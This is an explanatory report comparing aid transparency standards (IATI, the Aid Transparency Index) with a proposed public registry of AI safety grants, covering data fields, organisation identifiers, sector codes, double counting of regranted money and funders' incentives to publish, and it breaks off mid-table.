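# Lessons from aid transparency standards for a public registry of AI safety grants

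## What is an aid transparency standard, and what would a registry of AI safety grants be?

An aid transparency standard is an agreed format in which organisations that give foreign aid publish which projects they fund, who receives the money, how much they have promised and paid, and when. Every publisher fills in the same fields with the same codes, so a reader can compare a Swedish grant with a World Bank loan, and software can compare thousands of projects. The main standard comes from the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a voluntary body whose members include donor governments, governments that receive aid, United Nations agencies, foundations and charities. Donors to AI safety, most of them private, now give hundreds of millions of dollars a year but have no common format for reporting it. Aid donors have been trying to build a shared public record since 2008, and its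 weak points are now visible.

IATI began on 4 September 2008 in Accra, Ghana, at an international meeting on how to make aid work better. It addressed a basic problem, which was that governments receiving aid often did not know what donors were spending in their countries. Uganda is the usual example. In a January 2010 briefing for the British think tank ODI, Sam Moon and Tim Williamson cite a 2007 study that found twice as much project aid in Uganda as earlier counts had shown, and they mention similar stories from Sierra Leone and Afghanistan. *Aid and Budgets in Uganda* (2011), from the aid transparency campaign group Publish What You Fund, probably describes the same discovery when it reports that donors planned to spend almost double what the Ugandan government was aware of in the financial year 2006/7.

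A finance ministry in that position has to write its budget with incomplete information. Moon and Williamson describe how this causes problems throughout the budget cycle. Officials cannot plan several years ahead because donors rarely tell them how much they intend to give over the next three years. Parliament and civil society cannot hold the government to its plans when they cannot see all the money, and evaluators cannot judge a sector when the state does not know about much of the spending in it.

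In Paris in 2005, donors pledged to provide "timely, transparent and comprehensive information on aid flows", according to the British aid watchdog ICAI. In the Accra Statement of IATI (2008), signatories undertook to share more detailed and current information, to give more reliable figures for future aid "to the extent possible", and to agree common definitions and a common format by the end of 2009. According to IATI's *Powering Transparency* (2025), there were fourteen founding signatories, and members agreed the first version of the standard in February 2011, more than a year after the deadline. Britain's aid ministry was the first to publish, and the World Bank and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation soon followed.

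### The parts of IATI

People use the name IATI for several things that do different jobs, so a proposal for "an IATI for AI safety" could mean any of them.

The standard is a set of rules and contains no spending data. It specifies which facts a publisher gives about each activity, which codes to use, and how to write the information in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A single record covers an activity from start to finish, including individual payments.

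Publishers produce and keep the data. An aid agency writes a file in the IATI format, puts it on the web and tells IATI where it is. The registry is the list of those locations. Publish What You Fund's *About IATI* (2012) describes the original plan as a common standard plus an online registry to record where the data is. In December 2025 IATI retired the software that ran the registry. According to IATI's guide for developers, publishers now manage their entries through a service named IATI Account, and outsiders look them up on a public dashboard.

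The datastore combines the contents of the listed files. An IATI service continuously copies every file, picking up changes within an hour at best and a day at worst. A validator then checks each file against the standard, and the datastore loads the activities, budgets and transactions from files without critical errors. A publisher's file can therefore be online and listed while its data is missing from the datastore because the file has a critical error.

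Most users search the data through a portal and don't see the systems behind it. IATI directs newcomers to d-portal and offers the governments of partner countries (those that receive aid) a simpler tool for analysing finance by country. Donors have built their own portals, such as Sweden's Openaid.se, and anyone else can build one too because the data is free to reuse. d-portal gathers its data separately from the datastore, so searching each for the same information can give different results.

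The Aid Transparency Index, in which Publish What You Fund ranks major donors by the quality of their published data, is separate from all this. However, Publish What You Fund's *The International Aid Transparency Initiative* acknowledges that IATI helped pay for the Index's 2024 edition.

### IATI beside the OECD's statistics

Long before Accra, donors were reporting their aid to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. They still report every year, in two steps described in the OECD's *Creditor Reporting System* (2024). In the first quarter they send preliminary totals, which allow the OECD to publish a few headline figures quickly. In the second half of the year they send details of each item, which the OECD checks against the totals. The OECD designed its aid statistics mainly to measure donor effort, and a slow, careful count suits that purpose.

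The OECD's data is much less useful to an official who has to write next year's budget. When the OECD released its figures in XML in March 2013, the file covered 2010 and 2011. Publish What You Fund's *CRS, XML, IATI* (2013) argued that a shared file format did not make the OECD and IATI systems alike, because the OECD file gave yearly flows rather than actual transactions and was not meant to cover a project's whole life in one record. IATI also expects publishers to update at least every quarter, though most fall short. Publish What You Fund was campaigning for IATI at the time, but its description of the gap in timing has proved accurate.

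Brookings' *International Aid Transparency Initiative* (2024) examines which donors were active in nine countries that the United States had selected for help with stability. In July 2024, the OECD's project data was final only up to 2022. IATI data, searched through d-portal, was mostly complete for 2023 and had some entries for early 2024, along with plans for later years. For Mozambique, it showed that the World Bank had spent $609 million in 2023 and had budgeted $1,427 million for 2024. The same table had no 2024 figure for USAID, the American aid agency and the country's second-largest donor.

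That blank exists because the system is voluntary. The research organisation Development Initiatives describes the OECD figures as manually curated statistics that donors must submit, whereas IATI files usually come directly from an agency's management software. The IATI files are therefore available sooner and more detailed, but also less complete. For years, Development Initiatives' analysts were reluctant to use them.

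IATI had nonetheless grown to 1,754 publishers and 921,464 activities by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report also counts USD 245 billion of spending during that year and USD 115 billion of budgets for 2026. The spending figure includes payments by both donors and the organisations they fund, so it probably counts some money twice. IATI estimates that its data covers nearly two-thirds of official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid. A tenth of the publishers provide more than four-fifths of the data. Members fund and govern the initiative, and the United Nations Development Programme hosts its secretariat.

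### Grants for AI safety

AI safety grants pay for research on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), for work on AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use AI), and for training people to do either. Some funders of AI safety also pay for protection against engineered diseases, often from the same programme, and some support AI research in general, including safety. Anyone adding up AI safety funding therefore has to decide what share of these budgets to count.

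Most of the money for AI safety grants is private. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a nonprofit funding platform, puts Coefficient Giving far ahead of all other funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other foundations include Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Pooled funds, such as the Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, collect money from several donors and decide where it goes. Some rich individuals give through a process built around them, as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn does through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments provide less. Two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly fund university research on controlling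 and interpreting AI. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that combines public money with contributions from foundations and AI companies. There is no public breakdown of how much each contributed.

A shared registry would list AI safety grants individually, giving each one's funder, recipient, amount, date and purpose in a form that lets readers total them across funders. It could work as IATI does, with each funder publishing its own records in an agreed format and the registry linking to or collecting them. Or a third party could compile the records from whatever funders already disclose, which is how Manifund built its database, Trace. The first approach gives the records the funder's authority but relies on funders being willing to keep publishing. A third party doesn't need funders' permission, though it can only guess at what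 they leave out.

Regranting, in which an organisation uses a funder's money to make its own grants, complicates either version. Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes hundreds of small grants. A registry would need to show both steps without counting the same money twice.

A registry of grants also differs from a marketplace for proposals. The project announced in *We're building grantmaking.ai* is a public database of AI safety work seeking funding, with reviewers' opinions attached. It is meant to help donors choose among applicants. A registry would show donors what each funder had already paid for and, if funders were willing to publish their budgets, what they planned to pay for next.

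### Where the comparison strains

Aid donors are mostly public bodies that spend taxpayers' money, and the founders of IATI argued for transparency on that basis. The Accra Statement affirms that taxpayers and citizens of recipient countries have a right to know how donors spend aid. A minister whose department hides its aid spending can expect questions in parliament. Most AI safety grants come from private fortunes, on which the public has no such claim. American tax law requires foundations to file annual returns, and several AI safety funders choose to publish their grants, but private donors can usually disclose little if they prefer.

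For this comparison, how private funders behave within the aid system matters more than how governments do, and few private funders appear to report their giving. IATI's annual report cites a Publish What You Fund review of 26 major foundations, which found that eight reported to the OECD and three published to IATI. The Hewlett Foundation, involved in IATI almost from the start, was an exception.

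The recipients differ as well. Aid recipients include governments, whose finance ministries write a budget every year and need to know what aid is coming in. IATI's founders designed it partly to meet that need (Davies, 2015, *Evaluation of IATI as a Political Initiative*). Partner countries also help govern IATI, and Nigeria chaired its governing board from 2022 to 2024. Not all aid goes directly from one government to another, however. The Dutch foreign ministry sends more than 80% of its aid spending through intermediaries such as charities and international organisations.

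AI safety has no counterpart to the Ugandan finance ministry. Its grant recipients are research groups, policy institutes and many individuals. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or roughly $7,200 each, many of them to people starting a first project or changing careers. Some recipients grow much larger. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a research group, Timaeus, that started in 2023 on $143,000 and later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. But even a recipient of that size already knows what it has received, and it has no national budget to reconcile or other donors' projects to coordinate. The regular users of a registry would mostly be other funders, who would also be the ones asked to publish their grants.

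## Why did aid funders publish their data, and why have some pulled back?

Nobody can force a donor to join IATI, but large donors have had other reasons to publish. Governments promised at international summits to publish their data, and some then required the charities they fund to do the same. Since 2012, Publish What You Fund has also publicly ranked the biggest agencies. The summit pledges brought most large donors in, but the ranking probably did more to make their data usable. In the 2026 ranking, however, the three largest donor countries did worse than two years earlier.

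### Pledges at Accra and Busan

A much wider group of donors than IATI's founding signatories made promises at the Accra meeting. In its closing agreement, the Accra Agenda for Action, they said they would disclose "regular, detailed and timely information" on how much aid they gave and where it went. They also promised recipient governments rolling three-to-five-year plans with at least indicative amounts. The agreement did not specify a format for either.

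The next summit, at Busan in South Korea in 2011, was more specific. Donors agreed to adopt a common, open standard for publishing current and forward-looking information. They would announce their schedules by December 2012 and aim to finish by December 2015. However, the standard they settled on in 2012 had three parts: IATI, the OECD's project database, and an OECD survey of future spending. A donor that already reported to the OECD could therefore say it had met part of the standard.

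Davies evaluated IATI for its members in 2015, a few months before the Busan deadline. By then 351 organisations were publishing. At the end of 2014, IATI's publishers accounted for 94% of the aid given by members of the OECD's donor committee. That figure overstates how much aid was published, because it counts all of an agency's aid however little of it the agency publishes. Davies concluded that IATI had put transparency on the international agenda but that the data was still weak for the governments meant to use it. His evidence came largely from a survey and 35 interviews with IATI's committee members and publishers. These respondents might well be generous about IATI's influence, so their complaints about the data carry more weight.

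Donors had done only part of the work by the deadline. According to Publish What You Fund's *International donors moving toward greater transparency in aid programs but slowly*, more than half of the 46 organisations in its ranking scored below 60 out of 100. Davies had already pointed out that IATI had only "soft power" over its members and that each member decided whether to meet the Busan commitments. A donor that missed the deadline might be embarrassed, but it did not lose money or a vote.

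Governments still make pledges like these. According to IATI, the outcome document of a United Nations conference on development finance formally recognised the initiative in 2025. But the largest donors' scores fell the following year.

### Funding conditions and peer example

The summit pledges applied mainly to governments and international agencies, so they don't explain why most of IATI's publishers take part. Many of the other publishers are charities, and a good number of these publish because a funder requires it. In the early 2010s Britain made publishing to IATI a condition of its main grants to charities, and the Dutch foreign ministry later did the same for its larger grants.

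A charity that depends on a grant with this condition will produce the file, whatever it thinks of transparency. But it has little reason to make the file better than the funder's checks require, or to keep publishing once the grant ends.

Britain has had more trouble getting its own departments to publish. The UK government (2026) says that departments spending aid must publish their spending and results to IATI. It was responding to a review of nine departments outside the foreign ministry, each with at least £50 million of aid a year. The review found only 37% of their 2024 aid in the IATI data. Most of the shortfall came from the Home Office, which spends aid on supporting refugees in Britain. The review also found that publishing had dipped between the 2020 assessment and this one. The Home Office appears to have faced no penalty, although a charity can lose its grant for failing to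 publish.

It is harder to tell how much donors influenced each other by example. Davies's interviewees said that IATI membership made a donor more credible and that publishing was becoming a normal part of doing business. Britain, the World Bank and the Hewlett Foundation all published early, so later donors had examples to follow. But the governments among them also had to meet the Busan deadline, and the order in which they joined doesn't show whether they were responding to the deadline or to other donors. Research on the ranking provides better evidence on peer pressure.

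### How the Index scores a donor

The Aid Transparency Index scores each agency out of 100 using 35 indicators. Publish What You Fund's *2026 Aid Transparency Index Technical Paper* groups the indicators into five weighted components.

| Component | Weight | Examples of what the agency should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational planning and commitments | 15% | Strategy, annual report, audit, policy on who gets aid |
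| Finance and budgets | 25% | Future budgets, commitments, disbursements |
| Project attributes | 20% | Description, dates, location, sector |
| Joining-up development data | 20% | Type of aid, organisations involved, contracts |
| Performance | 20% | Objectives, results, evaluations |

The score depends heavily on format. For many indicators, information in a PDF earns 16.67 points out of 100, a web page 33.33 and a spreadsheet 50. Only information published in the IATI format can earn more than 50.

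Software tests the IATI data automatically. If even one of an agency's current projects passes the test for an indicator, the agency gets 33.33 points. The other 66.67 depend on how many of its projects pass and how fresh the data is:

score = 33.33 + (66.67 × share of projects passing × timeliness factor)

The timeliness factor is 1 for an agency that publishes monthly with a one-month lag. It is 0.925 if the agency publishes quarterly with a one-quarter lag, and 0.625 if it publishes less often than that and with a longer lag. If 80% of an agency's projects pass, it scores about 87, 83 or 67 respectively. An agency can therefore lose 20 points on an indicator for stale data, even when every entry is correct.

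Software can't tell whether a document labelled as an evaluation is one, so staff check some indicators by hand. They draw twelve items at random for each of twelve indicators. If fewer than six meet the definition, the agency loses all its IATI points for that indicator. Publish What You Fund acknowledges that the margin of error is wide. A quick calculation shows that an agency with 40% of its documents up to standard would pass about one time in three, while an agency at 60% would fail about one time in six.

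When the IATI data is missing or fails, researchers do a manual survey of the agency's website. They check at least five projects in the country that gets the most money from the agency. The agency can get up to 50 points if it always publishes the item in question, and gets none if it publishes it for only some projects.

Under these rules, an agency with complete, well-organised spreadsheets on its own website but nothing in IATI could score at most about 52, which counts as "fair" (40 to 60) on the Index. The Index measures both how open agencies are and whether they use IATI. That makes sense for a campaign to promote the standard, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agency is hiding something.

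Publish What You Fund also gives agencies a chance to improve before their final score. It collects data once, sends participating agencies detailed feedback, and collects the data again about four months later. Independent reviewers can dispute its findings or submit evidence it missed.

### What the ranking changed

In *A Race to the Top?*, published in *International Organization*, the political scientists Honig and Weaver (2019) tested whether the Index makes donors more transparent. They compared how transparent donors were before and after entering the Index, using data from 2006 to 2013. They also conducted more than 150 interviews between 2010 and 2017 to find out why some donors responded more than others.

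They found that the Index, produced by a small British charity, did change how donors such as governments and development banks behaved, though some responded more than others. It worked mainly through senior and professional people in aid. Officials came to see disclosure as part of doing their job well, their organisations learned how to do it, and they didn't want to look worse than their peers.

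The study has limits. Publish What You Fund picks agencies for their size and importance, and such agencies might have become more open without the ranking. The Busan pledge also came in the middle of the period, so its effects are hard to separate from the ranking's. The interviews help because people could explain what had influenced them, although officials may misjudge their own motives. The statistics end in 2013, so they don't show whether the effect lasts once a ranking becomes routine.

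*Aid Transparency Index 2024* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) reports that the average score rose by 6.0 points between the first and final rounds of the assessment. Scores had dropped between editions, then recovered once the next assessment began. Publish What You Fund takes this as proof that the ranking drives quality. The rise within an assessment is good evidence that agencies respond to feedback when a public score is coming. The drop between editions is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from Publish What You Fund making its tests harder over time, and agencies may also improve their data for the assessment and then let it slip. To discourage this, the scorers began looking at how often an agency had published over 24 months instead of 12 for the 2026 index.

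Britain used a ranking as an official target. According to the UK government's *UK NAP6 final status update commitment 2*, the state-owned investor British International Investment drew up a plan to raise its transparency, with success measured by Publish What You Fund's separate index of development finance institutions.

Being open can also help public agencies win public support for their budgets. Tilley and Jenkins cite a survey experiment by Heinzel, Reinsberg and Swedlund in which British adults learned about the foreign ministry's commitment to transparency and the project data on its website. Their support for aid spending rose, most of all among people who had been sceptical of aid.

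None of this shows that the aid itself got better. In *The promise*, a post for the launch of that year's Index, Weaver (2020) praised the work of tracking 47 donors but argued that the real promise of transparency was better and more accountable aid. She called for more support so that the Index could help deliver it. Weaver's *Policy Hype Cycles in International Development* treats the whole aid transparency movement since 2008 as a hype cycle, an idea taken from theories of technological innovation.

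### Cancellation and a paid revival

The 2024 Index recorded the highest average score in its history. All but one of the 50 organisations it covered published at least some data to IATI, and it rated twelve "very good", also a record. The British foreign ministry, the FCDO, gained 11 points in two years. Japan's aid agency gained 31.9, largely by restarting IATI publication after a gap in 2022.

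The Index itself was short of money. Two years earlier, Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* had reported that it might close without new funding. On 5 March 2025 Publish What You Fund cancelled the 2026 edition because it had failed to raise $300,000, according to Forster and Tilley (2025) in *Global aid dataset at risk with cancellation of 2026 Aid Transparency Index*. *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here's what it means*, a Publish What You Fund opinion piece in Devex, put the ranked agencies' 2023 spending at $237 billion, or 92% of all the spending published in IATI. The $300,000 was a little over a dollar for every million they spent that year.

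*How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* (Ainsworth, 2025) reported that the Index was back by June with a new business model. Governments and foundations had funded earlier editions, but now agencies could pay to take part. In return, they would get an in-depth assessment, tailored recommendations, official accreditation and a seal, according to Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index 2026 information pack*.

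One early supporter was the French development agency, AFD, which had been rated only "fair" in 2024. AFD's head of accountability says in *The goal is "Good"* (Cavenett, 2026) that the Index helps the agency's reputation, gets its work recognised and builds trust. She also argues that a shrinking aid budget makes it more important to account for the money. Her reasons are mostly about how an institution looks to others, which fits Honig and Weaver's account well.

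An organisation that takes money from the agencies it ranks has a reason to go easy on them. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* describes its safeguards against this. Publish What You Fund kept all the major donor-government agencies from 2024 in the ranking whether or not they paid, and it scores every agency with the same tests. At least three researchers decide borderline cases from the hand-checked samples, and if they can't agree, an outside academic decides. Two researchers calculate the final scores separately and compare them. Staff also investigate any indicator that has moved by more than 25% since 2024, in case an error in the download or the tests caused the change.

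These safeguards make it hard to raise a payer's score unnoticed. Agencies that don't pay are still at a disadvantage because they get no practice round and no detailed feedback. Publish What You Fund says that payers' scores may rise and non-payers' scores may fall as a result. The feedback process added about 6 points to scores on average in the last two editions, so a gap of that size between payers and non-payers could arise without any bias, although the payers would still have bought an advantage.

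A bigger problem is that a foundation or development bank can apparently avoid being ranked by declining to pay, since only major donor governments' agencies are guaranteed inclusion. The 2026 Index covered 33 organisations, down from 50. Those that paid were probably more confident in their data than those that stayed out, so the overall 2026 results may look better than they would have with the previous 50.

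Some of the conflict of interest isn't new, because donor governments also helped pay for earlier editions. The FCDO commissioned the 2025 review that criticised the Home Office, which suggests that Publish What You Fund is willing to criticise a paying client's government. After a single paid edition, it is unclear whether Publish What You Fund can keep doing so when its survival depends on renewals.

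### Who pulled back in 2026

Publish What You Fund released the new Index in early November 2026. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026) reports that Germany, the United States and Britain, which together gave more than 40% of official aid in 2025, had all become less transparent.

Germany's development ministry and its main implementing agency, which the Index scores together as BMZ-GIZ, fell from 75.2 to 59.7, just below the cutoff between "good" and "fair". The FCDO fell from 82.9 to 69.0, below its 2022 score, after gaining 11 points in 2024.

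Forster's 23.5-point drop for the United States compares the State Department's score of 42.6 with the 2024 score of a different agency, USAID. The State Department's own score fell only 6 points, from 48.6. The larger change was the loss of USAID, the more transparent agency. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, describe how the Trump administration cancelled about 83% of USAID's awards in early 2025 and dismantled the agency, while American aid continued without it. The 23.5-point drop is therefore the more useful number for anyone trying to follow that aid.

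Other donors did well. Twenty of the 33 organisations were rated "good" or "very good", and international bodies took the top five places. Spain's aid agency, AECID, came second to last in 2024 and then gained 57.7 points, the largest rise in the Index's history. AECID has since launched a data portal as part of a digital plan for 2026 to 2029. The agency's rise suggests that a low score often reflects a lack of effort, and that an agency that tries can fix it within two years.

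The three largest donors still publish much of their past spending, and the information now missing is mostly about the future. The FCDO doesn't publish full budgets for future years for the countries where it works, or complete country and organisational strategies. Germany has published less about its finances and plans. Publish What You Fund couldn't find a State Department annual report, a breakdown of the department's budget or a policy on how it decides where aid goes. The department's project data also leaves out budgets and objectives.

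The scoring rules give about 17 of the 100 points to an agency's plans: its total budget, budgets by country, organisational and country strategies, and project objectives. Losing most of those points would be enough to produce a fall like Germany's or Britain's. If either agency had chosen not to pay for the 2026 assessment, the loss of feedback might explain about 6 points, less than half of its fall. The change to a 24-month test of timeliness may also have hurt agencies that publish irregularly, but neither factor explains why the gaps are mostly in plans.

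Cuts to aid budgets are the obvious possible explanation for the pullback. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that major donors cut aid by more than 23% in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record, with a further 6.9% fall projected for 2026. A ministry making cuts may not know next year's figures, and it may not want to publish which countries will lose out. Forster rejects the first reason, arguing that donors still know what they currently intend to spend and can publish that, then update it when plans change. He runs the Index, so he has an interest in the argument, but he seems right that uncertainty alone can't justify publishing nothing. France also cut its aid, and AFD responded by signing up for more scrutiny.

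Aid cuts can't be the whole explanation, because agencies' scores were falling before the cuts. According to Donor Tracker's *Policy Updates*, Canada's and Australia's aid agencies each lost about 10 points in 2022, when total aid was not collapsing. Publishing good data takes staff time and senior people's attention, and if an agency withdraws either, its score will eventually fall.

### Which of these pressures could reach private funders?

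Most AI safety funders do not answer to voters and made no commitments at Accra or Busan. They also have less reason than an aid agency to publish their plans, since no finance ministry needs the figures. If governments that had promised to publish their forward budgets stopped doing so when money was short, a private foundation that made no such promise will probably be at least as quick to stop.

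Funders could make a joint pledge, which would take little effort. It would be more useful than the Accra promises if it named a format and set a firm date. But the funders most likely to sign are those that already publish their grants, and the aid pledges did little to improve data quality unless somebody checked. Leading by example has also had mixed results. Few large foundations followed Hewlett into IATI, but British foundations have been more willing to share their grants through 360Giving, a simpler format made for grantmakers. Private funders may be more likely to follow an example when publishing takes less work and the format suits them.

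Funding conditions could do more, at least for money that passes through several organisations. Coefficient Giving could require regranters such as BlueDot Impact to publish each of their grants in a common format. Donors to a pooled fund could ask the same of its managers. The British government could require the Alignment Project to state how much each contributor put in. These conditions would work as Britain's rule for charities did, because the organisation that has to publish wants the money. But they can't make original donors such as Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn publish, because nobody gives those donors grants.

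That leaves ranking, which Honig and Weaver's findings suggest could also influence private funders. They found that the Index worked through professional norms and comparison with peers, which foundation staff also care about, rather than by angering taxpayers, which would matter little for private money. A private foundation can also be scored on the same scale as governments. The Gates Foundation appeared about halfway down the 2024 Index, just below USAID and ahead of the Dutch foreign ministry.

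A ranking might not work as well on AI safety funders. Aid officials had publicly agreed for years that they should be transparent before anyone ranked them, so a low score showed them falling short of their own standard. AI safety funders have made no such agreement, and some may have good reasons to keep particular grants private. A ranking also needs enough comparable organisations to be meaningful. Publish What You Fund accepts only organisations with budgets of at least $20 million a year and 50 active projects, because it thinks smaller ones would gain little. Few AI safety funders are that large. The aid ranking also worked through funders' professional staff, which a rich individual with one or two advisers may not have.

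A ranking of AI safety funders would also need funding. The aid Index could seek money from dozens of governments and foundations and still fell $300,000 short. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving gives so much more than other funders that the organizers of a new ranking would probably end up asking it for money, though it would also be the most important funder to rank.

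## What must a grant record contain to be comparable and countable?

Publish What You Fund can use software to test data from dozens of agencies only because the agencies all describe their projects in the same fields. Readers can compare two donors only if both use the same name for the same recipient and mean the same thing by "health" or "research". A total is right only if it includes each sum of money once. IATI's standard has fields for all of this, but publishers can leave several of the most important ones blank.

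### Inside an IATI record

Each IATI record describes one "activity". IATI's *Activity Standard* lets publishers decide whether an activity is a large programme, a small project or some other grouping, so the number of activities a donor reports is a poor measure of how much the donor does.

The table below shows how a real AI safety grant might look in IATI. The facts come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which lists the 2025 grant that Coefficient Giving made to BlueDot Impact. The codes are made up, and a real file would put every entry inside XML tags.

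| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity identifier | XX-REG-1001-BD25 |
| Reporting organisation | Good Ventures, XX-REG-1001 |
| Title | BlueDot Impact: general support (2025) |
| Description | Three years of support for training people to work on AI safety |
| Participating organisations | Funding: Good Ventures. Implementing: BlueDot Impact, YY-REG-2002 |
| Status | Under way |
| Start date | June 2025 |
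| Sector | Publisher's own code, "Global Catastrophic Risks", 100% |
| Budget | Blank, with a code giving the reason |
| Transaction | Commitment, June 2025, $25,649,888, to BlueDot Impact |
| Document | Link to the grant's web page |
| Results | Blank |

IATI's *Activity Standard Summary Table* gives the rules for each field. The activity identifier combines the publisher's organisation code with the publisher's own reference for the project, and it must never change. Software can then recognise an update to an old grant, and other organisations can refer to the grant in their own records. The reporting organisation is whoever issues the record. Anyone republishing data about other people's activities can set a flag to say so, and a compiler like Manifund would have to set it on nearly every record.

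Each participating organisation has a role, such as funding the work or carrying it out, and an organisation with two roles is listed twice. The status is a code, and the dates can include planned and actual start and end dates. The sector field records what the money is for. If a project covers several sectors, the publisher gives each a percentage, and these must add up to 100.

Money is recorded in two places, budgets and transactions. Budgets show planned spending in periods of no more than a year, and count as indicative unless the publisher marks them as committed. Transactions record what has already happened, with a type, a date, an amount and a currency. A full record of the BlueDot grant would have one commitment of $25.6 million, a budget for each of the three years, and a disbursement for each payment the funder made. Adding the commitment to the disbursements would eventually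 count the full grant twice, so any total has to use only one type of transaction.

Publishers can also link to documents and report results. IATI (2026) counted 441,986 document links from 929 publishers, though its software could open only 57% of the documents. Results are much rarer. Davis and Coe (2018), in *IATI Data for the Future*, tried out IATI data with American and British aid officials and found that most publishers gave no results. One result they found read "Honey – Baseline: 103, Target: 104", with no explanation of what was being measured.

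IATI requires every record to include an identifier, reporting organisation, title, description, status, dates, participating organisations and a sector. Budgets and transactions are optional, so a record can be valid without any financial information.

### One organisation, many names

IATI's *Aid in Motion* (2025) gives the example of the World Health Organization, which publishers enter as "WHO", "W.H.O." or "Organisation mondiale de la santé". A computer treats these as three different organisations unless each name is accompanied by the same code, XM-DAC-928. But many publishers enter only a partner's name.

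A funder can publish flawless data and still be hard to trace, because its name also appears in records that its grantees write. The research group AidData ran into this problem when it imported IATI's records. *The Maturing of the IATI Data Standard* (Scott, 2014) lists dozens of ways in which publishers had referred to Britain's aid ministry, then called DFID, including "DFID TB grant", "DFD" and "Ukiah from the Department for International Development". Most had no identifying code, and some had a wrong one. None of these mistakes came from DFID, which used its own code correctly.

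IATI's *Organisation Identifiers* advises publishers to build codes from numbers issued by official registers. The code NL-KVK-24428291 combines a code for the Dutch trade register with an organisation's number in it. IATI can issue its own code for a genuine organisation that no register covers. Some publishers still get their own codes wrong. Code for IATI's *Where are reporting organisation identifiers inconsistent with the IATI Registry?* lists publishers whose data gives a different code from the one they registered. The Acid Survivors Foundation appears under both a Pakistani registration number and a code from IATI's own series.

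Publishers are easier to identify, because IATI has a searchable list of their codes. But no central list existed for the roughly 15,000 other organisations they work with. In 2025 IATI's staff gathered the codes already in the data into a reference list, which now updates daily and feeds into d-portal. One publisher saw from the analysis that it had left out organisations' names in 243 places, and added them within a week. IATI says it hasn't had the capacity to follow up systematically with the other publishers.

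AI safety has far fewer organisations, so one person could probably keep the list, but they would need to record former names and mergers. Coefficient Giving was Open Philanthropy until recently, and according to Manifund, the Swiss funder Macroscopic has had two earlier names. The research group Timaeus had merged with an organisation called Resolution by the time of the $160 million grant, so someone searching for Timaeus would miss that money unless the list connected the two. IATI's format has a field for old identifiers, which would help with renamed funders.

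Individuals are harder to identify, because company and charity registers don't cover them. Two funders supporting the same researcher might use different versions of her name, or both prefer not to publish it. A registry could assign codes only to grants, not to people, but then nobody could add up what a person had received from several funders.

### Sector codes hide disagreements

A shared list of codes makes records look comparable even when publishers interpret the codes differently. Davis and Coe found that some donors put only official aid into IATI, while others included all their foreign assistance. Many also used broad sector codes where narrower ones existed. When British officials wanted to know which crops donors were supporting in each country, the researchers had to write a program to search project descriptions for crop names, and they still couldn't tell where the gaps in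 funding were.

IATI recommends the OECD's five-digit purpose codes and lets publishers add codes from their own lists. This is a sensible compromise because a donor can keep its internal categories while outsiders use the shared codes for comparison. It works only if the shared codes are detailed enough for the questions people ask.

AI safety funders have no shared codes, and even one funder's categories can mislead. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has a topic called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but it lists the BlueDot grant and a $954,911 grant for AI safety bootcamps under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It does list a $12,545 workshop on AI governance under the AI topic. The first page of the database shows nine grants under that topic, worth $12.3 million together. Filtering for AI would return those nine but miss the BlueDot grant, which is more than twice as large as all of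 them combined.

The database also lists some grants under two topics without a percentage for each. A $1.7 million grant to a Turkish animal charity appears under both fish welfare and farm animal welfare, so adding up the topic totals would count it twice. IATI's percentages prevent this, although for a general support grant they are only the publisher's estimate of how the recipient will use the money.

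Funders can also change a grant's category after publishing it. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the autumn of 2026, apparently because the funder had moved grants to other dates or categories. Compilers have to add their own categories too, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause areas in its Trace database and may have got some wrong. A registry should keep the funder's category and the compiler's in separate fields so readers can see who assigned each one.

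### Counting regranted money once

If Organisation A gives $10 million to Organisation B, which passes $4 million of it to Organisation C, the two grants add up to $14 million even though only $10 million has entered the field. Both records are correct, but adding them counts the $4 million twice.

The FCDO's guidance for the organisations it funds shows how IATI deals with this. Each organisation publishes only the activities it is responsible for and names only its direct funder. B reports the $10 million as incoming money and gives the identifier of A's activity. C does the same for the $4 million, citing B's activity. Software can then trace the money from C to B to A, and no organisation has to know the whole chain. If B has several donors, it reports each one's money as a separate incoming transaction, with the identifier of that donor's activity.

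To find the new money, the software subtracts every grant that came out of another grant on the list:

new money = all grants listed − grants paid for out of other listed grants

The method depends on the identifier attached to incoming money. IATI "strongly recommends" that publishers include it but does not require it. If B leaves it out, the software can identify the payments from A to B and from B to C, but it can't determine whether C's $4 million came from A.

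Large programmes can cause double counting inside a single organisation. Under IATI's rules, publishers that split a programme into projects should record transactions only at the lowest level. But in the FCDO's suggested model, the organisation records incoming money for the programme and again for each project within it. A simple sum would therefore be too high, though a careful reader can remove the repeats because the project records list the organisation as its own funder.

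Without links between a grant and the money that funded it, a registry can count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which had granted $9.15 million to others by 1 November 2026. Adding the two gives $34.75 million, but some of BlueDot's grants probably came out of the $25.6 million, so up to $9.15 million could be counted twice. The exact amount is unclear because BlueDot has other donors, and its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total.

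| If BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million | Counted twice | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely | $9.15 million | $25.6 million |
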